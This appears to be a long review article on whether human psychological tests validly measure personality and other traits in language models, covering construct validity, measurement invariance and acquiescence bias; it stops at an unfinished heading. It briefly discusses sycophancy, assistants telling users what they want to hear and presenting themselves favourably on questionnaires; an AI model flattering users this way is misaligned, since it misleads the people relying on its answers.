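# Measuring AI minds: do human psychological tests work, or are new concepts needed?

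## How a psychological test gets its meaning

Psychological tests are standardised sets of questions or tasks that measure attributes such as intelligence, attitudes and personality. Psychologists wrote them for people, but since the early 2020s researchers have also given them to AI systems, mainly large language models, the technology behind chatbots. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's results on academic and professional exams with the distribution of human scores, and other groups have given models IQ tests, personality inventories and questionnaires about psychopathy. The results describe a model in the terms used for people, such as an IQ or a level of extraversion, but researchers disagree about whether those terms mean the same thing when applied to a machine.

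*Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026), a paper urging researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests, compares the practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, perhaps because of motor vibration, but a robot has no pulse, and nobody would conclude from a reading of 0 that it had died. The monitor is useful on a human wrist because its reading is linked to a heartbeat, and the robot lacks that link. The analogy assumes part of its conclusion, since everyone knows that a robot arm has no heart, whereas it is an open question whether a language model has anything like a personality or a working memory. Still, the analogy is useful because it shows the importance of the link between the number and the attribute being measured.

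A language model is a program that learns patterns from enormous quantities of text and uses them to continue whatever text it receives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers make one in stages. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the program to produce a base model. In post-training, they refine the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, for instance by training it further on selected material, or by rewarding the outputs that people prefer and penalising the rest. The assistant will give some answer to almost any questionnaire item. *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) points out that anyone can average those answers into a psychopathy score, whether or not the score reflects anything in the model.

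### How psychologists build a test

The Big Five, the standard model of human personality, consists of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Much of the work on AI personality uses questionnaires built on this model, including the BFI-2, whose history is unusually well documented. In *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, Soto and John (2017) began by defining the traits. Extraversion, for example, is a construct, an attribute that psychologists infer from behaviour because nobody can observe it directly. Drawing on earlier studies of human personality, Soto and John divided extraversion into sociability, assertiveness and energy level, and split each of the other four traits into three facets.

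Next, they looked for items in data from 1,137 adults in Oregon, many of whom had rated themselves on hundreds of adjectives and thousands of short phrases. They wanted wording that correlated more strongly with one trait than with the others. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. "Act as a leader" correlated .39 with extraversion and .25 with conscientiousness, the next closest trait. They combined it with the adjective "dominant" to make the candidate item "Is dominant, acts as a leader". The full pool had 110 candidates.

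Then 1,000 adults from English-speaking countries, half men and half women, rated themselves on all 110 items, and Soto and John kept 60. They balanced every scale between forward-keyed items, where agreement indicates more of the trait, and reverse-keyed items, where it indicates less, so that a tendency to agree with everything would not raise a person's score.

Soto and John used a close relative of factor analysis to check whether the 60 items of the BFI-2 fell into five groups as intended. Factor analysis starts from the correlations among all the answers. For example, people who call themselves outgoing also tend to call themselves energetic. The method identifies a few underlying dimensions, or factors, that could account for many such correlations at once. Peereboom and colleagues distinguish an exploratory version, in which the analyst derives the factors from the data, from a confirmatory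 one, in which the analyst specifies beforehand which items belong to which factor and then measures how closely that model reproduces the observed correlations. An item's loading is the strength of its tie to a factor. All 60 items loaded most strongly on the intended dimension, and these loadings averaged .60.

Soto and John also checked reliability, which is how consistent a measurement is across items, occasions or wordings. Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of consistency across items, rises towards 1 as the items vary together, and it was between .83 and .91 for the five scales. These figures could be too high, because Soto and John had chosen the items using the same answers. So they repeated the work on a fresh sample of 1,000 website visitors and on 470 students, adding retests and ratings by people who knew the respondents. The interpretation of an individual's score depends on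 all of this evidence.

A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, mention a test of reasoning about data on which scores depended heavily on a habit of choosing "probably true" over "certainly true", whatever the item was about. Because such a habit is consistent, it can raise the test's reliability while making the score a worse measure of reasoning. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) therefore treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity.

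Psychologists still argue over how to define validity, which concerns what a test score means. Sühr and colleagues adopt a strict definition from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, under which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. Statistics alone cannot settle whether the attribute exists. Sühr and colleagues give the example of working memory, which psychologists proposed in 1974 as distinct from short-term memory. Evidence that the two are connected but separate accumulated over some twenty-five years of experiments, longer than anyone has spent studying the traits of language models.

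### Equal scores, unequal traits

Psychologists often write the relation between a trait and the answer to one item as a straight line:

X = a + bT + error

Here X is the answer, T is the respondent's level on the latent trait (the unobserved quantity the model assumes underlies the answers), a is the expected answer when T is zero, and b is the item's loading. The error term covers everything else that affects the answer. A large b means the answer carries a lot of information about the trait. If b is zero, the respondent still gives an answer, but it carries no information about the trait.

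Suppose an invented item has a = 2 and b = 0.8 in people, but a = 3.4 and b = 0.1 in language models. If a person and a model both score 3.8, then, leaving the error aside, the person's trait level is (3.8 − 2) / 0.8 = 2.25, while the model's is (3.8 − 3.4) / 0.1 = 4. The small loading also makes the model's estimate more sensitive to chance. If chance pushes an answer up by 0.1, the estimate rises by an eighth of a point for a person but by a whole point for a model. At T = 2, both lines give an expected answer of 3.6, so researchers whose subjects all happened to be near that level would see people and models answering alike and might wrongly conclude that the test works equally well on both.

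The condition that fails here is measurement invariance. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gave a definition that goes back to the psychometrician Mellenbergh:

F(X | T, group) = F(X | T)

F stands for the distribution of answers, and the vertical bar means "given". The condition means that, among respondents with the same level of the trait, knowing which group someone belongs to does not help predict their answers. The groups may still differ in their average level of the trait, and a test that satisfies the condition will show that difference correctly.

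Researchers usually test for this with confirmatory factor analysis, by estimating a and b in each group and comparing them. If only the loadings (the b's) match, a one-point difference in the trait shifts the answers equally in both groups. Comparing group averages also requires the intercepts (the a's) to match. The strictest standard adds equal error variances. Meredith thought this mattered for fairness, because if a selection test is noisier for one group, equally qualified candidates have different chances of being selected.

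Invariance fails among people too, often in small ways. Meredith analysed twelve cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men, all well educated and about 53 years old, and got a fully satisfactory fit only by letting some intercepts and error variances differ between the sexes. Wu, Li and Zumbo held that nobody should assume comparability between countries without evidence. It is hard to see why comparisons between language models and people should be exempt from this requirement.

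*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) raised the point for AI early on. The 2026 paper by Sühr and colleagues illustrates it with a real test item, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Among 470 people, the item loaded .60 on openness, so the trait accounted for about 36% of the variation in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was .25, so openness accounted for about 6% of the variation, and the item loaded almost as strongly on neuroticism.

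This evidence is thin. The 100 "respondents" are a single 2023 model answering repeatedly, with only chance differences between runs, and 18 of the 60 items had to be dropped because every run gave the same answer. A loading can be low simply because the respondents barely differ on the trait. Sühr and colleagues report that other ways of creating variation, such as telling the model to play different personas, also failed to produce invariance, which strengthens the evidence. But it is unsettled whether one model resembles a single person or a whole population, and no one can calibrate a test on one person.

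### What a construct predicts

If people and models did pass the invariance test, the same pattern would lie behind both sets of answers, but we would still have to decide what to call it. Most psychologists have since used Cronbach and Meehl's answer, that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a system of laws that tie it to other constructs and to things people can observe.

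Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. Other results favor anxiety. The scores correlate .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an established anxiety scale, and they are highest in patients with a diagnosed anxiety state. They barely correlate with social class or career aims, although a measure of ambition should. Researchers can keep the anxiety interpretation because all the relations it implies were found. Even then, Cronbach and Meehl insist that researchers only adopt a construct and never demonstrate that it is correct.

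On this account, a questionnaire alone does not justify applying the word "anxiety" to a machine. But one construct can apply to very different kinds of thing. Cronbach and Meehl observe that physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and of the gas in a room, although they measure the two by entirely different operations, because a single theory connects both to one quantity. A machine could likewise share a trait with people even if no human questionnaire could detect it there, but the relations that give the trait its meaning would have to hold for the machine, and somebody would have to check that they do.

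An employer can learn something about a human candidate from a bar exam pass because, among people, passing goes together with much else that lawyers do, including not making up precedents. GPT-4 also passed the exam. Sühr and colleagues compare this with a Wyoming case in which a federal judge sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that AI had invented. One case can't show how often this happens, and the system that invented the cases may not have been GPT-4. But it does show the need to check whether an AI that passes the exam also avoids making up precedents.

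Cronbach and Meehl warn that the same evidence may convince one researcher that a test measures "aggressiveness" and another that it does not, if the first includes repressed hostility in the term and the second means only open assault. People who disagree about whether an AI model is "intelligent" are often in the same position.

### The argument against transferring human tests

Sühr and colleagues use the term "ontological error", a mistake about what kind of thing exists, for treating an AI's score on a human test as a measurement of the human trait without first validating the test for AI. They distinguish two ways this interpretation can be wrong.

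Population mismatch occurs when a test's items were calibrated on a population that the test taker does not belong to. The BFI-2's item loadings were estimated from adults' answers, and a language model is not part of that population. Sühr and colleagues compare this to giving young children the SAT, an admissions test for older adolescents. The children may well have mathematical ability, but the SAT was not calibrated to measure it in them.

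Construct mismatch is a deeper problem. Psychologists arrived at the Big Five by summarising how people differ from one another in thinking, feeling and behaving, and people have bodies and grow up among other people. If models differ from one another in other ways, the five human dimensions are the wrong summary of them, even if the item statistics look similar. Anxiety might be a useless category for models, and some dimension that matters a great deal in models might have no human counterpart.

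New items and a new calibration sample can fix a population mismatch, but a construct mismatch requires a new theory of what there is to measure, which better statistics on the old questionnaire will not supply. GPT-4's weak loading on the "inventive" item could reflect either mismatch, as Sühr and colleagues acknowledge. They conclude only that researchers cannot use the item to measure the model's personality.

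They make the same complaint about benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare models. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training on law would therefore raise a model's average far more than extra training on chemistry, and it would be odd to call that gain an increase in general intelligence. A correlation between a new "intelligence" benchmark and older ones does little to show that any of them measure intelligence, since they might all be tracking the amount of computation used in training.

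Defenders of benchmarks argue that they rank models well, whatever the scores mean, and the machine-learning researcher Moritz Hardt has argued that such rankings have driven much of the field's progress. The best evidence comes from a study in which Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two famous image-recognition benchmarks. Accuracy changed considerably, but the order of the models stayed the same. Sühr and colleagues accept this but deny that it makes the scores valid measurements. They argue first that accuracy changed so much that specific values are "essentially meaningless". That seems too strong, since figures that shift but keep their order still carry some information. Their second argument is better. Rankings hold steady only when all the models have learned from the same data, and people and language models have not. A model that beats a human sample on one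 task may lose to it on the next, so stable rankings support comparisons between similar models but not between models and humans.

The paper argues against transferring human constructs to AI "without substantial evidence", and it predicts that some AI-specific traits will overlap with human ones. Its arguments support this position, but not the complete ban its title suggests.

Many of these demands are older than the paper. In 2024 Löhn and colleagues set out seven requirements for giving psychological tests to language models and reviewed 25 studies against them. The survey *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) lists the seven as reliability, validity, suitability to what models can do, non-disclosure of the test material, valid comparisons, sound translations and transparency. Most of these would also suit any human test. Non-disclosure matters more for language models, because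 their training data may include a published questionnaire and its scoring key. Cronbach and Meehl had already discussed a human version of this problem, arguing that a test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves pupils' scores but not their schoolwork. Other 2024 work covered in the survey proposed practical remedies, such as generating new items by a set procedure and shuffling the answer options.

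Researchers can borrow the mathematics of human testing without borrowing the tests. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* (2025) recommends estimating the properties of each benchmark item and choosing items to suit each model, as adaptive exams do for people. Sühr and colleagues also want factor analysis and invariance tests, applied to new instruments. Researchers disagree about whether to borrow the constructs and the questions.

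*Machine Psychology* (2023) proposes using human tests and experiments on language models much as psychologists use them on people. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends adapting and revalidating the tests. Researchers would keep a construct's role in its network of predictions, rewrite every item that presupposes a body or a life history, and then test the new items on models. Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should instead find out how AI systems differ from one another and build new concepts and tests from those differences.

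## Answering habits that pass for personality traits

New tests take years to build. A quicker first step is to check whether a model's answers to existing tests depend on what the items say. A respondent who agrees with every statement still gets a score on any questionnaire, and gets the same score next week. Psychologists call this habit a response bias, meaning a tendency to choose one end of a scale, or one labelled option, whatever the item says. Its best-known form in people is acquiescence, or yea-saying.

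Psychologists were already arguing in the 1950s about whether answering habits were being mistaken for personality traits. The California F scale, a questionnaire meant to measure authoritarianism, correlated with ethnocentrism, rigidity, dogmatism and suggestibility. Jackson and Messick (1956), in *The Measurement of Authoritarian Attitudes*, suggested that a habit of agreeing with the wording might explain these correlations better than the content of the items did.

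The usual remedy is to mix forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, as Soto and John did in the BFI-2. On a neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while a yea-sayer agrees with both. If the scale had only forward-keyed items, the two would give identical answers, and no statistical analysis could tell them apart. A scale with only reverse-keyed items has the same problem, except that the yea-sayer looks calm.

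The early paper *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* found that language models agreed with both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. The researchers gave a 50-item Big Five questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 and compared the answers with those of about a million people. They flipped the answers to the reverse-keyed items, so that a high number always meant more of the trait, then measured "agree bias" by subtracting the reverse-keyed average from the forward-keyed one. People averaged about zero. GPT-4 scored 0.6, which is higher than 89% of people but not extraordinary, while the other two models scored an extraordinary 1.5. The researchers suspected that training on human feedback caused the bias, since raters may prefer models that agree with them. With only three models, they could not investigate this much further.

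### Splitting an answer into trait and bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turned the same idea into a measurement model:

X = m + k(T − m) + B + error

X and T are the answer and the trait level, as before. The midpoint of the scale is m, which is 3 on a five-point scale, and k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. B is the respondent's bias, positive for a yea-sayer and negative for a nay-sayer. Reversing an item flips the direction of the trait but leaves the bias alone. Over many items the errors roughly cancel, so a respondent's forward mean is T + B and the reverse mean is 2m − T + B. Solving these two equations gives the two estimates:

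trait = m + (forward mean − reverse mean) / 2

bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) / 2 − m

A person who averages 4 on the forward-keyed items and 2 on the reverse-keyed ones has a trait estimate of 3 + (4 − 2) / 2 = 4 and a bias of (4 + 2) / 2 − 3 = 0. A model that answers 4 to every item has a trait estimate of 3 + (4 − 4) / 2 = 3 and a bias of (4 + 4) / 2 − 3 = 1. The agree bias from 2023 is twice the bias defined here, so GPT-3.5's 1.5 corresponds to 0.75.

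The model's trait estimate of 3 does not mean it is "moderately neurotic", because its answers carry no information about neuroticism. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) found that researchers risk a similar mistake with questions about values. They posed 18 dilemmas to nine models and swapped the labels of the two options half the time. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 chose option B in 20 of 20 trials under both orderings. Averaging over the orderings hides this bias toward B, because it gives each course of action exactly 50%, which is also what a model with evenly balanced values would produce. A personality trait estimate near the midpoint likewise means little unless the bias estimate is reported with it.

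### What varies between models and what varies between people

Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models that had been through post-training, counting each as one respondent. Of these, 46 were open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The other ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok available in spring 2026. The researchers gave every model a 300-item Big Five inventory, worded as it is for people, and started a fresh conversation for each item. They compared the models with 20,993 people who had taken the same inventory.

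A second battery, which 1,507 people had completed in a laboratory, added 24 measures of risk preference. Some were questionnaires and some were tasks, such as choosing between lotteries. Tasks can be keyed too, by making the risky lottery sometimes option A and sometimes option B. A risk-taker then chooses whichever option is risky, while a respondent who favors B keeps choosing B. Together the two batteries contain 29 instruments, counting each trait or facet as one.

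The main test is the correlation between respondents' forward and reverse means. It is negative if respondents differ only in the trait, because those with high forward means have low reverse means, and positive if they differ only in bias, because both means rise and fall together. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance of the two means equals the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait, so the sign of the correlation shows which varies more.

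The correlation ranged from −.69 (agreeableness) to −.82 (neuroticism) in people, and from +.61 (agreeableness) to +.81 (extraversion) in models. Five models gave the same number for all 300 items, but excluding them lowered the range only to between +.55 and +.74. If r is this correlation, bias accounts for (1 + r) / 2 of the differences between respondents, which is 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people.

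These percentages describe only differences between models. If post-training had made every model equally calm, neuroticism would hardly vary among them, and bias would account for most of the differences in their scores even though each model really was calm. But in Meyer and colleagues' estimates for individual models, the models cluster near the midpoint on all five traits. If they were all calm, they should have been well below it on neuroticism.

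The clustering could, however, come from a habit of choosing the midpoint. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 47 text-generating models answer workplace questionnaires as if they were particular Lithuanian employees. On a bias index built on the same half-sum, the median model's tendency to agree was only 0.21 human standard deviations above people's. But the models agreed less than people with forward-keyed items and more with reverse-keyed ones, and these differences largely cancelled. The gap between forward and reverse means was 1.20 points in the median model and 2.00 in people. The median model also chose the midpoint for 38% of its answers, against 21% for people. Such a habit pulls the trait estimate towards 3 without affecting the bias estimate, and Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their equation has no term for it. Because the models in the Lithuanian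 study were playing a part, it does not establish that they have the same habit when answering for themselves, but it gives a reason to add the term.

Some psychologists distrust reverse-keyed items altogether. Van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013), in *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*, studied 700 patients with inflammatory bowel disease who filled in a fatigue questionnaire in which half the items asked about fitness instead. They concluded that the reversed items had not prevented biased answers and had added mistakes from inattention and confusion. Someone who agrees with both "I feel tired" and "I feel fit" may tend to agree with any statement, or may have misread one of the two.

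Some AI systems do seem to misread reverse-keyed items. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each answer option instead of text. One of these, Microsoft-Decision-1, answered the forward-keyed items much as people did but agreed with the reverse-keyed ones far more than people did. Its average answer to "I usually resist new ideas" was 3.86, compared with 1.86 for people. It seems to have treated most negated statements as positive.

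Misread negations do not explain the main result, though. When Meyer and colleagues dropped every reverse-keyed item containing a negation from the Big Five analysis, the correlations barely changed. Van Sonderen and colleagues concede that, without reversed items, nobody can tell an acquiescent person from one who sincerely agrees with every item. A clinic measuring fatigue may reasonably accept that risk to avoid confusing its patients, but the risk is much harder to accept with respondents whose answers vary mostly because of bias.

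### Consistency without a trait

Researchers often defend personality scores for models by pointing to high reliability. The same equation explains why that defence can fail. Once the reverse-keyed answers have been flipped, two items keyed the same way share both the trait and the bias, so their covariance is the variance of T plus the variance of B. Two items keyed in opposite ways still share the trait, but the bias pushes them apart, so their covariance is the variance of T minus the variance of B. On a long scale where a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the average covariance is approximately

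var(T) + (1 − 2p)² × var(B)

Suppose the bias has a variance of 0.9 and the trait has a variance of 0.1. With no reverse-keyed items, the average covariance between items is 1.0 and the scale looks very consistent. The average falls to 0.325 when a quarter of the items are reversed, and to 0.1, the variance of the trait alone, when half are reversed.

The models' answers followed this pattern closely. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated −.95 with the average correlation between items, compared with −.41 in people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' Cronbach's alpha was between .85 and .96, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments the models' consistency fell to about zero, with an alpha of −.52 on one of the risk tasks, while people's answers remained consistent. Meyer and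 colleagues got similar results from the models in ten prompting set-ups, which varied the order of the answer options, how the answer was read off, and whether a model could see its earlier replies.

So we can learn very little about a model from a high alpha on a mostly forward-keyed scale. A high alpha can also mislead when the keying is balanced. In the 2023 paper, Llama 2 answered the balanced BFI-2 as 100 different personas. The resulting alpha was .94, above the human .87, but the factor model needed to interpret alpha fitted the answers badly.

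### Making a profile by choosing items

The model that answers 4 to everything can be given almost any personality, depending on which items are scored. On forward-keyed extraversion items it scores 4, and on reverse-keyed neuroticism items each 4 flips to a 2, so it appears outgoing and calm. On reverse-keyed extraversion items and forward-keyed neuroticism items, the same answers make it appear withdrawn and anxious. By contrast, the person who averaged 4 on forward-keyed items and 2 on reverse-keyed items gets a trait score of 4 from either set.

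A model need not be this extreme for the problem to matter. In Meyer and colleagues' equation, the gap between a respondent's forward-only and reverse-only scores is twice the size of the bias. They compared the two scores on the 14 instruments that allowed it. The average size of the bias was 0.09 for the average human profile and between 0.15 and 0.99 for the models, with larger values on the risk instruments than on the personality instruments. A company that wanted its model to look cautious, or a critic who wanted it to look reckless, could often achieve this through the choice of questionnaire. Researchers without such an aim may skew their results by accident, because many published scales contain mostly forward items or mostly reverse items.

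Scoring mistakes can cause similar distortions. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that, in the first version of an earlier study, they had forgotten to flip the models' answers to reverse-keyed items before comparing them with people's. Correcting the error changed the ranking of the models. They now recommend checking one item with an obvious human answer, such as the one about resisting new ideas, before trusting any comparison.

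### Larger and newer models

Larger open-weight models showed only slightly less bias. The correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −.14 and −.25, depending on the trait, and was never statistically significant. The proprietary models showed less bias, averaging 0.23 across the 14 instruments, compared with 0.48 for the open-weight models.

Meyer and colleagues conclude that even the most capable models remain outside the human range, which seems too strong for the personality inventory. The median proprietary model was about as biased as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as biased on openness and extraversion. The gap looks wider when they compare the models with the average human profile. They justify this comparison by saying that averaging removes noise from the human answers. But averaging over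 thousands of people also cancels out the biases of those who tend to agree and those who tend to disagree, and the models get no such benefit. With only ten proprietary models in the comparison, a fairer conclusion is that the best ones have a milder form of the problem.

The bias also depends on how a model is run. When Won and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 through a subscription command-line program, it stuck to one letter on 61% of the dilemmas. The figure was 39% through the developer's programming interface and 22% with reasoning switched on. Meyer and colleagues ran the proprietary models on the risk instruments without reasoning, so those results may overstate how biased the same models are with reasoning on.

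Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. In the Lithuanian study, where models answered with minimal reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items by 1.12 points, less than the older GPT-5.4 mini's 1.51.

### Where the bias might come from

The natural suspect is sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to tell users what they want to hear, which was roughly the explanation offered in 2023. Meyer and colleagues doubt it. Sycophancy should make models lean towards agreement, but the models in their sample scattered on both sides of zero, some saying yes too often and others no. Nor does a wish to look good fit the pattern. A model presenting itself favourably would claim to keep its cool and deny that it worries, so the effect would turn up in the trait estimate. (That is also a warning about balanced questionnaires, since removing response bias does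 not remove flattery.)

Other studies also find leanings in both directions. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models about legal texts, sometimes asking whether they agreed with a classification and sometimes whether they disagreed. In English, the models leaned towards "no" in both cases, even though it meant opposite things, with one exception when the question asked about disagreement. There was no clear pattern in German and Polish. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports strong leanings towards "yes" in some recent models and towards "no" in others.

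This evidence rules out a single push towards agreement that all models share. Post-training could still push models in different directions, since developers use different data and methods. Comparing base models with the assistants made from them would test this directly, but Meyer and colleagues tested only assistants. They did find that a model's bias keeps its direction and size within one type of instrument, though less so between questionnaires and tasks, so it isn't mere noise. The bias is a fairly stable habit of the model, but it has nothing to do with the trait named on the questionnaire.

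### A faulty instrument or nothing to find

Meyer and colleagues leave open what the missing trait variation means. The questionnaires may be at fault. "I like to go to parties" presupposes a body and a social life, so a model with stable dispositions might have no sensible way to express them in its answer. Or there may be no stable disposition to find, because a language model's behaviour depends so heavily on the text it is given. Either explanation would produce the same results on these 29 instruments. Writing items for models does not necessarily settle the question. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) reports that an acquiescence index still correlated .44 to .64 with a main scale of one such questionnaire.

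The tools that exposed the fault all came from human psychometrics: reverse keying, an explicit model of the latent trait, and the distinction between reliability and validity. Researchers had often borrowed the questionnaires without these tools. Reversing the answer scale for every item did not help, but Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing it for only half the items. This method is untried, but it might separate trait from bias without requiring new statements.

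There is already some evidence that models do have individuality. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models rate over 100,000 words on qualities such as pleasantness, morality and concreteness, and collected 74.9 million ratings. Because every model rated the same words several times, the researchers could split each rating into four parts: the models' shared rating of the word, the model's general leaning towards high or low numbers (the response bias), its consistent differences from the other models on that word, and noise. These word-specific differences accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for how strongly a word suggests men or women. In simulated data without such differences, their estimated share never reached 0.1%.

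A model's peculiarities on one quality also predicted its peculiarities on the others better than another model's did, so they are related. Kriegmair and Wulff do not yet know whether these peculiarities persist when the words appear in a conversation, or whether they predict anything a model does. A distinctive way of rating words is far from a personality, but it is a stable difference between models that remains after response bias is removed, and the Big Five questionnaires had found very little stable difference of this kind.

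## Whether AI models differ along human traits

An extraversion questionnaire is useful because some people are more outgoing than others. Likewise, a Big Five score can tell AI models apart only if they differ in the trait it measures. Published studies seem to disagree about whether they do. Some report reliable personality scores, while others find almost no differences between models. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies counted different things as a respondent.

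### One model in 1,250 roles

The strongest evidence for human traits in models comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), published after peer review in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The researchers gave 18 models, including versions of PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral and GPT, two Big Five questionnaires and 11 tests of related attributes such as aggression and creativity. To get variation they could analyse, they asked each model to answer in character. Combining 50 short self-descriptions (such as "I like to remodel homes") with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer scale produced 1,250 simulated respondents per model.

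Two tests of the same trait should agree closely, and much more closely than tests of different traits. In Flan-PaLM 540B, a post-trained Google model, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated .90 on average, while scores for different traits correlated .39. The researchers wanted a gap of at least .40, which GPT-3.5 Turbo missed with correlations of .84 and .55. In the better models, the scores also related to the other tests as they do in people, with more agreeable characters reporting less aggression. Base models failed, and in the base versions of Llama 2 the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait were practically unrelated.

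The researchers could also set a trait to one of nine levels by describing the character with adjectives such as "talkative" or "silent", qualified by "a bit", "very" or "extremely". On a scale from 1 to 5, Flan-PaLM 540B's median extraversion score rose from 1.07 at the lowest level to 4.98 at the highest.

All of this variation is between characters played by the same model. It shows that the model has learned how human traits go together, and that a questionnaire can detect which character it is playing. *From Five Dimensions to Many* supports this reading. The study gave models the Big Five answers of 816 real people and had the models fill in nine other questionnaires as those people. The pattern of correlations between the questionnaires closely matched the human one (R² above .88). But being able to play both introverts and extraverts does not make a model either one, and if a few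 adjectives in the prompt can move a score across the whole scale, the score mostly reflects the prompt.

That is still worth measuring, since developers give assistants a character through written instructions, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4o is more extraverted than Llama 2. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García also warns against blindly trusting surveys developed for human characteristics.

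Even in role-play, the five human factors appeared only partly. Serapio-García and colleagues tried factor analysis as an exploration, though they considered it unsuitable for their data because the same 50 self-descriptions kept recurring. Over 72% of the items loaded on the expected factor in Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, but fewer than 45% did in Llama 2-Chat 7B and post-trained Mixtral. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* had also failed to find the human five-factor structure.

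### The same answers on another run

Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, compared 22 models using 11 questionnaires in Russian on personality, anxiety, depression, aggression and attachment. They ran each questionnaire three times at each of several temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Personality scores hardly changed, while anxiety and depression scores changed more. The researchers note that people's traits are also more stable than their symptoms.

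Part of that resemblance may arise because the study measured instability by dividing the standard deviation by the mean. A standard deviation of 3 points gives 5% when the mean is 60 but 50% when the mean is 6, so a scale on which models score low will look less stable even if its scores vary by the same number of points. Some of the largest values did come from scales with very low means, including one for depression. DeepSeek-R1 reached 223.6%, which is exactly what four scores of zero and one non-zero score would produce. Fedorinina and colleagues advise caution about these values, though they think the variability is partly real.

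Fedorinina and colleagues also report good consistency across items, with Cronbach's alpha between .749 and .885 on the BFI-2. But each model saw a whole questionnaire at once, so it could fit later answers to earlier ones. When asked to explain their answers, models often mentioned avoiding contradictions, though Fedorinina and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations may not reflect how a model arrived at its answers. Serapio-García and colleagues had presented every item separately to keep earlier answers from influencing later ones.

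They caution that the validity of the scores remains uncertain, that the profiles may reflect common patterns in language, and that stable answers need not come from stable internal states. They use "psychological profile" only as shorthand for a pattern of answers.

Psychologists expect more of a trait than consistent answers across repeated runs. *LLMs Aren't Human* (2026), by Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, lists six requirements: a trait should be an internal disposition, last over time, hold across situations, distinguish individuals, influence behaviour and summarise that behaviour aptly. After reviewing earlier research, they concluded that models fully met none of the six, although for several the evidence was mixed rather than negative. Repeated runs at different temperatures test only a small part of this list, and a model that answered 4 to every item would look perfectly consistent.

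*PTCBENCH* (2026) shows that an AI system's personality scores can be repeatable but still vary across situations. Under neutral conditions, five trials gave nearly identical scores. The researchers then described different locations to the same systems. Ordinary models' scores shifted within limits, but the conscientiousness score of AutoGen, a framework for building AI agents, fell by nearly 20 points in several locations.

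The two studies also disagree about neuroticism. *PTCBENCH* found it consistently low to moderate, but Fedorinina and colleagues found it high in almost every model on an inventory by the psychologist Hans Eysenck. The studies used different questionnaires and models, and Fedorinina and colleagues worked in Russian, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. Eighteen of the 22 models also scored high on Eysenck's Lie Scale, which is meant to catch people who present themselves too favourably. A person trying to make a good impression would normally also deny being anxious, so even if each score is repeatable, the combination does not match a familiar human profile.

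In the Russian data, different anxiety scales correlated between .437 and .755 across the 22 models. Claims about differences between models need this kind of evidence, where each respondent is a separate model. However, anxiety questionnaires mostly consist of complaints to be rated for severity, so the scales could also correlate because some models tend to choose higher numbers than others.

Fedorinina and colleagues also asked 15 volunteers to complete the questionnaires and then give them to a chatbot they used regularly. Across 40 scales, the correlation between each person's scores and their chatbot's ranged from .442 to .881. The researchers suggest that models partly adapt to their users. But if most people and most chatbots score low on the same scales, a chatbot's scores will also correlate with a stranger's. A better test would check whether each chatbot matched its own user more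 closely than it matched the other 14 volunteers.

### What separates 244 models

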